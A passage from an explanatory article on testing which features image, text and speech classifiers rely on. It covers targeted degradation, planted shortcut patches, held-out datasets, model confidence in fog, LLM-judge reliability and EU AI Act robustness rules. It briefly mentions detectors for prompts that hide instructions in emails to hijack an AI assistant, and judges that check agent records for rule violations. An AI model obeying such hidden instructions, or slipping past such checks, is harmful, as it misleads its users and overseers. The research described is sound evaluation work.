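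Zhou and colleagues describe the result as a marked improvement in robustness. Whether that is right depends on how robustness is measured. The original Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.5% without any image, so degradation removed 45% of the accuracy it gained from clean images. If we use the same baseline after fine-tuning, the loss was only 18%, which would be a large improvement. But fine-tuning may have taught the model to guess answers from the wording of the questions. If its score without an image had risen to 50%, for example, the loss would be 31%.

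Researchers could separate these effects by fine-tuning another copy of the model for just as long on clean images alone, as Jang and colleagues did with VGG-19. Zhou and colleagues do not report such a comparison in their main results, but they did test a rough substitute, SenseNova-SI, which is a version of InternVL3-8B that its developers trained on other spatial questions. They say that training for such models generally assumes clear images. SenseNova-SI scored 57.9% on clean images and 53.3% on degraded ones, compared with 42.5% and 40.1% for InternVL3-8B.

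Learning more about spatial questions thus seems to have raised the score on degraded images by 13 points, apparently without special training on degradation. The drop also nearly doubled, from 2.4 to 4.6 points, which fits the original claim to some extent because the more skilled model had more accuracy to lose when the images got worse. But the larger drop by itself is not evidence of skill, because the scores on clean images already showed which model was better.

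Knowing how an image was degraded does not seem to be enough for a model to interpret it. When the prompt named the type and severity of the degradation, Qwen3-VL-8B's average score rose by only 0.8 points. Asking Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to identify the degradation before answering lowered its score from 48.8% to 47.0%, and it sometimes mistook one kind of degradation for another.

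## Which experiments can show what feature a model relies on?

Targeted degradation, which worsens one suspected feature and leaves the others intact, is better than uniform degradation at showing which feature a model relies on. Blurring a whole bird photograph damages both the bird's bill and the photographer's watermark, so a bird classifier's accuracy falls whichever one it depends on. Damaging only one of them should lower accuracy only if the classifier depends on that one.

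### A two-by-two test

The simplest design tests the model on the same pictures in four conditions: with only the suspected relevant feature degraded, with only the suspected shortcut degraded, with both degraded, and with neither degraded.

Suppose that the bill and the watermark each give the classifier one measurement, which averages +1 for cockatoos and −1 for egrets, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two classifiers add up these measurements and answer "cockatoo" if the total is positive. The "bill classifier" gives the bill four times as much weight as the watermark, and the "watermark classifier" does the reverse. With weights *b* and *w*, and added noise of standard deviation *m* on the bill and *n* on the watermark, accuracy is

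Φ((*b* + *w*) ÷ √(*b*²(0.25 + *m*²) + *w*²(0.25 + *n*²)))

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The table uses noise with a standard deviation of 2.

| Condition | Bill classifier | Watermark classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Noise on both | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Noise on the bill only | 72.7% | 95.9% |
| Noise on the watermark only | 95.9% | 72.7% |

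When the noise on both cues is equal, swapping the weights leaves the formula unchanged. The two classifiers therefore have the same degradation curve under uniform noise, but the targeted conditions distinguish them.

The experimenter has to add the same amount of noise to each cue, though. With noise of 0.5 on the bill and 2 on the watermark, the bill classifier would score 95.9% in both targeted conditions. It would seem to rely on the two cues equally, even though it gives the bill four times as much weight, because the bill received only a quarter as much noise.

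The condition with both features degraded can reveal that a model uses one as a backup for the other. Suppose a classifier uses the bill when it can and falls back on the watermark otherwise. Degrading either one alone would hardly lower its accuracy, so someone who ran only those two conditions might conclude that it used neither.

None of this shows that bills are relevant and watermarks are not. The experimenter has to know that already.

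### Noise on the object or its background

In real photographs, researchers can separate an object from its background. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) paid workers to outline the main object in about 26,000 photographs from ten categories, such as ships, birds and trucks. They called the collection RIVAL10. They then added random noise to the pixels of either the object or the background, using the same seven strengths for both, with ten trials at each strength.

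*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* kept the comparison fair by leaving each network's existing features unchanged and training only a new final layer on the ten categories. Its appendix lists accuracies of 91.8 to 99.7% on undegraded images.

Some networks tolerate noise anywhere better than others do, so the researchers divided the difference between the two conditions by the largest difference possible at that average accuracy:

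relative foreground sensitivity = (*B* − *F*) ÷ (2 × the smaller of *M* and 1 − *M*)

Here *B* is accuracy with noise on the background, *F* is accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), and *M* is their average. A network with *B* = 80% and *F* = 60% has a sensitivity of 0.33. One with *B* = 98% and *F* = 90% has a sensitivity of 0.67, although the difference between its two accuracies is smaller. The measure is unstable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. Lowering the second network's *B* from 98% to 97% would reduce its sensitivity to 0.54.

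On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise on the background. But on surprisingly many pictures, often of ships, background noise harmed highly accurate networks more. Maps of the regions that seemed to influence the networks highlighted water and coastlines for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds. Surprisingly, networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes had the lowest foreground sensitivity. The maps alone would not have revealed this, because they overlapped the objects to a similar degree in every kind of network.

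Reliance on the background may not explain all the accuracy lost when noise is added there, because strange surroundings might also interfere with how a network processes the object. Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and retrained the final layer on the resulting pictures. Only the vision transformers then reached high accuracy. The researchers suggest that in other designs, a change in one region affects how the network processes the rest. If so, part of the loss occurs because the noise is unfamiliar, even when it is confined to the background.

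### Shape, texture and colour

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image classifiers, have a reputation for relying on texture, mainly because of a 2019 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks often named the object the texture came from, while people usually named the one the shape came from.

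Many of these pictures were poor tests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that when networks could choose from all their usual labels, they recognised the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. The usual score doesn't show how low these rates are because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

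Even with better pictures, a cue-conflict test shows only which cue a network follows when two disagree, not how much it relies on each cue in an ordinary photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured that reliance by suppressing one kind of feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces while mostly keeping edges to suppress texture, and removed colour. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the originals, uncorrected for chance.

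| | Shuffled 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled 6 × 6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The convolutional network ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy from the fine shuffling than from the smoothing. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the parts of an object, and have no built-in bias towards texture. Better training made the same design much less vulnerable, so the design alone did not determine which features the network relied on.

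The pattern was different for other kinds of image. When ResNet-50 was trained on medical images, removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most datasets, and when it was trained on satellite and aerial images, smoothing the texture did so on all of them. Relying on texture may be reasonable, since texture is good evidence that a patch of land is a field. Relying on colour in a tissue slide is harder to judge, because the colour may come from one laboratory's stain.

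These comparisons have the problem of the unequal noise on the bill and the watermark. Shuffling a picture into 36 pieces may simply do more damage than smoothing it. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale:

damage = 1 − (*J* after degradation ÷ *J* before)

*J* is the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories, calculated from simple image measurements rather than from the tested networks. Damage is the fraction of *J* lost, so a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 is a damage of 0.25. The experiment compared blur, which suppresses texture, with warping, which disrupts shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur, which reverses the earlier conclusion and suggests that they rely more on texture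 than on shape.

Besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffling with warping and the edge-preserving smoothing with ordinary blur. Even before matching, at one representative setting of each operation, blur hurt four of the five networks more than warping did. Blur also weakens edges. On a scale where 1 means fully preserved shape, Burgert and colleagues had scored a similar blur at 0.66 and their own smoothing at 0.80. The choice of operations therefore probably explains part of the reversal.

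The claim that a network relies more on texture than on shape depends on the operations used to degrade the images and on how the damage is measured. Comparing two networks under the same operation is safer. For example, the finding that modern training made ResNet-50 less vulnerable to shuffling does not depend on how much blur is equivalent to a given amount of shuffling, though training with similar distortions might explain some of the improvement.

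### Removing a cue from a text

An editor can sometimes remove a suspected shortcut from a text without changing what the text means. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this for MNLI, a sentence-pair test in which words like "never" help identify contradictions. A language model proposed surface cues, and a statistical check kept ten that predicted a label. Another language model then rewrote sentence pairs to remove each cue while preserving the relation between the sentences. *UNMASK* counted a classifier as relying on a cue if the rewriting lowered the classifier's probability for the label associated with that cue.

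The older classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten cues, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. One cue was "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. This cue multiplied the odds of its label by about ten in the training data, yet neither classifier relied on it. A strong correlation in a dataset does not by itself show that a model uses it.

The researchers also tried film reviews, where the cues were words that express an opinion. None of the 13 words they could test passed. They had expected this, because such words convey what the task is about. A rewrite that preserves the opinion must express it another way, so a classifier that responds to the opinion should not change its answer.

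In a check of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label, so a classifier might have been right to change its answer on the other six. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that editing out one pattern can alter other properties of the text, and that their method often removed several cues together, which can exaggerate each cue's apparent effect.

### Planting a shortcut

An experimenter can also add a shortcut where it doesn't belong. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, trained a network on small photographs from ten categories, then continued training it with a faint 4 × 4-pixel patch in the corner of every car picture. Afterwards they compared the network's answers with and without the patch on 9,000 test pictures of things other than cars.

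Adding the patch changed 33.5% of the network's answers after the contaminated training, compared with 1.2% before it. The patch covers only 16 of 1,024 pixels, and the 1.2% is its effect as damage or as an unfamiliar mark. Nearly all of the 33.5% must therefore come from what the network learned in that training. The network had also become bad at recognising cars without the patch, getting only 48.3% of them right.

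The experimenters chose the strength of the patch partly because it had a large effect in trial runs, so the 33.5% figure can't be used to estimate how much real shortcuts matter. They also counted every changed answer, not only changes to "car".

A follow-up experiment tested the diagnosis by trying to remove the patch's effect with further training. The training data included 50 new examples, about half of them correctly labeled pictures of other things with the patch added, and the rest ordinary cars. The share of answers that the patch changed fell from about 34% to about 10%. With the same pictures but no patches, it fell only to about 25%. This is strong evidence that the network had learned to associate the patch with cars.

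They also built a medical example by selecting chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart in the training set came from one X-ray view and every normal chest from another. The network correctly classified 98.2% of the test images that followed this pattern and 39.6% of those that broke it. None of these images were degraded. As with the image detector NPR, a score below chance points to a misleading cue.

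### Holding out a whole dataset

When researchers have no particular shortcut in mind, they can instead remove one source of data from the training set and see which parts of the classifier depended on it.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this with classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI assistant. The input to the classifiers was the internal activity of a language model as it processed each prompt. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets, many of which contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising a prompt's source was often enough to label it.

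When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. Across four language models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

To find the features responsible, Fomin retrained a simple linear classifier without each dataset and tracked the weight it gave to each feature:

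retention = the smallest value of (weight without one dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

A feature's retention is its lowest weight when any one dataset is left out, divided by its weight with all the data. For example, a feature whose weight is 2.0 with all the data and never falls below 1.8 has a retention of 0.9 and seems stable. In Fomin's experiment, one feature kept only 3% of its weight when a particular dataset was left out. Fomin classed features with a retention of 0.5 or less as dataset shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

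A feature with low retention depends on one dataset, but it may still be relevant to the task. For example, if only one dataset contains attacks hidden in emails, a feature that detects them could lose its weight when that dataset is missing. A stable feature may also reflect an accident that all the datasets share. When Fomin removed 14 features classed as shortcuts, the AUC fell by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that the usual scores were too optimistic than it does about which features were responsible.

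### A testing procedure

Combining these methods gives a more reliable test than any one of them.

1. Name the suspected relevant feature and the suspected shortcut before testing, and write down what each hypothesis predicts in all four conditions. This prevents anyone from choosing an explanation to fit the results. It gives no protection if the model uses some third feature.

2. Compare models with similar clean accuracy, which stops a difference in skill from looking like a difference in features. Their features may still differ: in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), two classifiers that were both good at recognising glasses relied on quite different spurious patterns.

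3. Vary the severity of each targeted degradation. A single setting may be too mild to have any effect or so harsh that every model fails, and a full curve reveals both problems. Since there is no agreed unit of damage, it is worth checking whether the conclusion holds under more than one way of matching.

4. Degrade each feature in several ways, for example by blurring the bill, covering it and painting over it. This makes it less likely that the result comes from a side effect of one method, such as the false edges that shuffling creates. Several methods may still share a side effect, so the experimenter should also apply them to an unimportant area of the same size.

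5. Run the retraining control on the same targeted degradation. It can rule out that the damage destroyed the information the task needs, but not show which features the original model used.

6. Plant a known shortcut in a copy of the model and run the whole test on it. If the test does not detect the planted shortcut, its failure to find one in the original means little. Natural shortcuts may be harder to detect, so the planted ones should include faint examples. In trial runs by Zhang and colleagues, halving the strength of the patch cut its effect from about 33 points to 13.

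7. Test the model on data from another source. If accuracy holds up, the model probably did not depend heavily on accidents of the original collection, although both sources may share the same shortcut. If accuracy falls, ordinary differences between the sources could be the cause.

The fake-speech detectors in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* show why the second step is needed. On clean recordings, the standard detector had an error cost of 0.004, while another detector, whose training included trimming silences from recordings, had a cost of 0.203. Adding four seconds of silence to the start of every recording multiplied the standard detector's cost by 64 and slightly lowered the other's, which is good evidence that only the standard detector relied on silences. Removing the low frequencies multiplied the standard detector's cost by 34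 and the other's by 9, but the standard detector's cost rose by only about 0.13, while the other's rose by 1.6. Because their costs on clean recordings were so different, the standard detector looks far more sensitive to low frequencies when we compare ratios, but less sensitive when we compare differences.

The procedure can still miss a feature that nobody thought to degrade. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes this situation formally, with one core feature, several shortcuts, and edits that may cover only some of them. It also allows for a second error, in which an edit passes an automatic check despite having altered the core feature. A model could then seem to rely on a shortcut when it was responding correctly to the change in the core feature.

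Degrading both features partially checks for features the experimenter has overlooked. If an experimenter completely destroys the bill and the watermark and the classifier still gets 80% right on a balanced two-label test, it must be using something else. A fall to 50% is less informative, because the damage may have disrupted a third feature too.

Automated searches can suggest more candidate cues, but only of the kinds they can express. Ravuru and Srivastava's method requires each cue to be a rule that a computer can check, which excludes differences of topic or style. In one collection of chatbot answers, none of its 95 candidates passed the statistical check. The researchers could not tell whether the collection lacked surface cues or had some that their rules could not describe.

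## What does the drop say about whether to trust a model?

People who ask whether they can trust a classifier may want to know whether it relies on appropriate features, such as a bird's bill instead of a watermark, or how often it will be right on the inputs it will receive. A classifier can do well on either count and badly on the other, as these imaginary cases show.

| | Accurate in use | Inaccurate in use |
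|---|---|---|
| Appropriate grounds | A bird classifier that relies on bills and plumage, given sharp photographs | The same classifier, given photographs from a camera that blurs every bird |
| Inappropriate grounds | A pneumonia detector that recognises the portable scanner used for the sickest patients, in the hospital that supplied its training images | The same detector in a hospital that uses one scanner for everybody |

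A sharp drop under blur is direct evidence that the classifier will often be wrong on blurred photographs, so it lowers trust in the classifier's accuracy on them. As explained earlier, the drop is also weak evidence that the classifier's grounds are appropriate, so it slightly raises trust in those grounds.

How much it matters which features a model relies on depends on the use. Somebody sorting holiday photographs may need only accuracy, while a bank should not use a model that relies on applicants' race, however accurate it is. The features also matter when conditions may change. The pneumonia detector, for example, is accurate only until the hospital replaces its scanners. But if a buyer has a labelled, representative sample of the inputs the model will receive, measuring accuracy on that sample is much better than inferring it from the features the model uses.

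### Choosing between two models

Suppose model A gets 95% of clean inputs right and 55% of degraded ones, while model B gets 92% and 88%. If a share *p* of the inputs is degraded, their overall accuracies in percent are

A = 95 − 40*p*, and B = 92 − 4*p*

These are equal when 36*p* = 3, so A is better only while fewer than about 8.3% of the inputs are degraded.

| Share of inputs degraded | Model A | Model B |
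|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| 5% | 93.0% | 91.8% |
| 8.3% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

The calculation does not depend on which features either model uses. Even if A relied on bills and B on scenery, B would label more photographs correctly if a fifth of them were blurred. If the buyer could reliably detect blur, sending clean photographs to A and blurred ones to B would raise accuracy to 93.6% with the same share of blurred photographs.

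The test must also use the kind and severity of degradation that the model will encounter. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small multimodal models to name the object inside a red box, choosing from four options. They measured the fog by visibility in metres instead of numbered levels. Accuracy stayed close to its fog-free value down to a visibility of about 60 metres, then fell to chance between about 16 and 4 metres.

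At all five fog levels in the standard benchmark, which corresponded to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres, every model stayed within 5 points of its clean accuracy. Someone who ran only the standard test would have seen an almost flat curve and might have deployed the model in much thicker fog. The visibility figures depend on computer-estimated scene depths, so they could all be wrong by the same factor, but the standard levels would still fall outside the range where the models fail.

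### Confidence and declining to answer

An accuracy drop does less harm if the model's confidence falls with its accuracy, or if the model declines to answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs are degraded. If both models answer everything, model A makes 130 mistakes and model B makes 88. If A passes the degraded photographs to a person who gets them right, it makes only 40. A is then the better choice if a referral is less than about a quarter as bad as a mistake, because its 200 referrals leave it with 48 fewer mistakes than B.

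Whether real models behave like this depends on how researchers measure uncertainty. Fauzan and Surya recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer and also asked it to state its confidence. Separately, they added an option to decline, worded either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". The table gives the results in the thickest fog (visibility of about 2 metres), where accuracy was no better than guessing.

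| Model | Accuracy | Average probability of its answer | Average stated confidence | Declined: "too unclear" | Declined: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 68% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 84% | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 38% | None readable | 100% | 100% |

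The first four models remained confident while guessing. Visibility was less than a sixth of the distance at which their accuracy had fallen halfway to chance, but their average probability had not yet fallen halfway. Yet they usually declined to answer when they had the option, especially if the option stated the reason. In slightly thinner fog, with visibility at 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B declined 85% of questions with the "too unclear" wording and 53% with "I don't know".

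A model can also decline too often. Qwen3-VL-4B reached its halfway point for declining at a visibility of about 20 metres, but its accuracy did not fall halfway until 12 metres, so it must have declined some questions that it would have answered correctly. A rate of declining is informative only when compared with the rate on clean inputs. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of questions about clear photographs, so its 100% rate in fog does not show that it was responding to the fog. Hao and Floresca had the same problem with the model Ovis, which declined to classify all 2,930 undegraded photographs of the retina.

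How often the models declined to answer also depended on the form of the question. When Fauzan and Surya asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a dog, the four confident models declined at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres, compared with 85 to 97% for questions with four options. In the thickest fog, they answered "no" almost every time. A buyer who has tested whether a model declines on one kind of question can't assume that it will decline on another.

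Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a similar failure in low light. Qwen2-VL-2B recognised the food in 99 of 100 photographs, but in only 22 after Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise. Its stated confidence fell by 3 percentage points, and the probability it assigned to its answers fell by 6.

Those probabilities had been useful under milder darkening, when a correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 92% of the time, although only eight answers were wrong. In the darkest photographs, this figure fell to 62%, which is not clearly better than chance. Ferdous therefore recommends checking an image's quality before giving it to the model, instead of relying on the model's confidence afterwards. In the example with models A and B, this check would serve the same purpose as A's decision to decline.

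Larger models may have the same weakness, but the evidence is less direct. In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on degraded medical images that radiologists still considered usable. They measured confidence by how consistently a model answered in ten attempts, and overconfidence as confidence minus accuracy. By this measure, overconfidence grew as the images got worse.

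The gap between consistency and accuracy would grow even if the models' consistency never changed, because accuracy fell. The paper describes a "severe accuracy collapse", but the average loss across all models and both levels of degradation was only 3 points. Giving the same answer may also be justified if the degraded image still contains the information needed to reach it.

A model that can decline to answer won't necessarily do so. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested language models on clinical questions with the correct answer removed from the list. GPT-4o chose "insufficient information" more often than any other model tested, but still only 38% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may do better.

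Confidence can also become less reliable before accuracy falls. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) found that mild corruption could increase accuracy while making models' probabilities a worse guide to whether their answers were correct. They chose images for which the models' predictions were sensitive to corruption, so this may be less common in ordinary use.

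### Accepting or rejecting a judge

Khomiakov and Frellsen's noise rule accepts a language model as a judge only if its accuracy declines significantly when noise is added to its inputs. The best argument for the rule is that a judge whose verdicts never change with the evidence is useless, however stable it looks. The rule is also easy to apply because a program can add noise without analyzing the text, though measuring accuracy still requires some correct labels.

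*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite the answers a judge has to assess. As with the MAWILE tool described earlier, some edits should leave the score unchanged because they preserve the meaning, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or making the answer longer. Others should change the score because they reverse the correct verdict, for example by turning a harmless answer into a harmful one. The Harness's main advantage over the noise rule is that it specifies whether each edit should change the score.

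The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. If a typo makes a judge change a correct verdict without changing the answer's meaning, the error counts towards the accuracy drop that the noise rule requires, but it is a fault by the Harness's standard of stability. The table shows how each approach would probably treat four imaginary judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

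| Judge | Noise rule | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer the same verdict | Rejects it | Rejects it, because it misses the reversals |
| Understands the answers and copes well with damaged text | May wrongly reject it | Accepts it |
| Often changes a correct verdict after a trivial edit | Wrongly accepts it | Rejects it |
| Looks only for the phrase "I can't help with that" | Wrongly accepts it | May wrongly accept it |

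The last judge could pass both tests. Noise destroys the refusal phrase, so accuracy drops. An edit that turns a refusal into a harmful answer also removes the phrase, so the verdict changes as it should. Only a paraphrase that rewords the refusal would reveal that the judge relies on the phrase.

Accuracy does not always decline steadily as damage increases, which is another problem for the noise rule. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) damaged the text, pictures and sound that accompanied 273 questions. When the pictures were very noisy, all 14 models did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. The researchers do not identify the cause. Perhaps the models stopped relying on the text once it was obviously unreadable, which would be sensible but would flatten the slope that the noise rule measures.

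Dev and colleagues tried the Harness on four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often, on average, the judges gave the expected score. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges mostly give a yes-or-no verdict about dangerous content, while on PERSUADE they score school essays from 1 to 6.

| Change to the item | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
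|---|---|---|---|
| None, the same item again | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout only (three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Correct verdict reversed | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes cause more trouble than wording changes, but the first row makes this doubtful. The judges gave the expected score on only 37.5% of the unchanged essays, so layout can't be responsible for most of the failures there. Layout does seem to matter on HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing caused more trouble. The judges also recognised only half of the reversed verdicts on FORTRESS, no better than chance.

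Each of the three datasets contributes only ten original items. If a judge passes eight tests out of ten, its true pass rate could plausibly be between 49% and 94%. A sample this small is enough to identify a terrible judge, but not to choose between two decent ones.

A separate test shows why a gate needs both kinds of edit. The judges assessed records of AI agents at work, 16 edited to break the rules and 16 edited to follow them. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, missed five violations and wrongly flagged one compliant record. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two and wrongly flagged four. Both were right on 81% of the records, but Gemini would be the better choice if missed violations are worse than false alarms. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records that the software had edited to break the rules.

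With larger samples and checked edits, the Harness would be better than the noise rule for deciding which judges to accept. The noise rule is more useful for quickly finding judges that may be ignoring their input, as long as someone investigates those judges instead of rejecting them automatically. A judge can pass either test without using the right features, as the example of the judge that looks for a stock phrase shows.

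### What official rules require

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, which would presumably include images from a dirty lens. The instructions must include the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

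The article requires neither a minimum accuracy nor a degradation curve. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. But a sharp drop under conditions the system is likely to meet would count against the system, whereas the noise rule requires a decline. The article also allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, so a system that reliably hands blurred images to a person might comply even if its own accuracy on them is poor.

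Article 15 covers a system's performance and security, but not the basis for its decisions. The pneumonia detector that recognises a scanner could meet its declared accuracy for years in a hospital where the scanner used still correlates with pneumonia. Other parts of the Act come closer to addressing the basis for decisions, including a duty on providers of high-risk systems to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to discrimination.

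The robustness duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as remote biometric identification;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, under Annex I.

The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the timetable. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly after it. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

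Older safety standards also focus on how often a system fails. Lohn lists the failure rates for several of them. Under IEC 61508, a general industrial standard, the weakest level for systems in occasional use allows about one failure in ten uses. If every wrong label counted as a failure, model A would meet that level as long as fewer than 12.5% of its inputs were degraded, and model B as long as fewer than half were.

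These levels apply to whole systems, so a classifier that makes mistakes may be acceptable if something else catches them. The weakest level Lohn gives for aviation is one failure in a thousand hours. Without a backup, a classifier that processes ten images a second would need to be about 99.999997% accurate to meet it.
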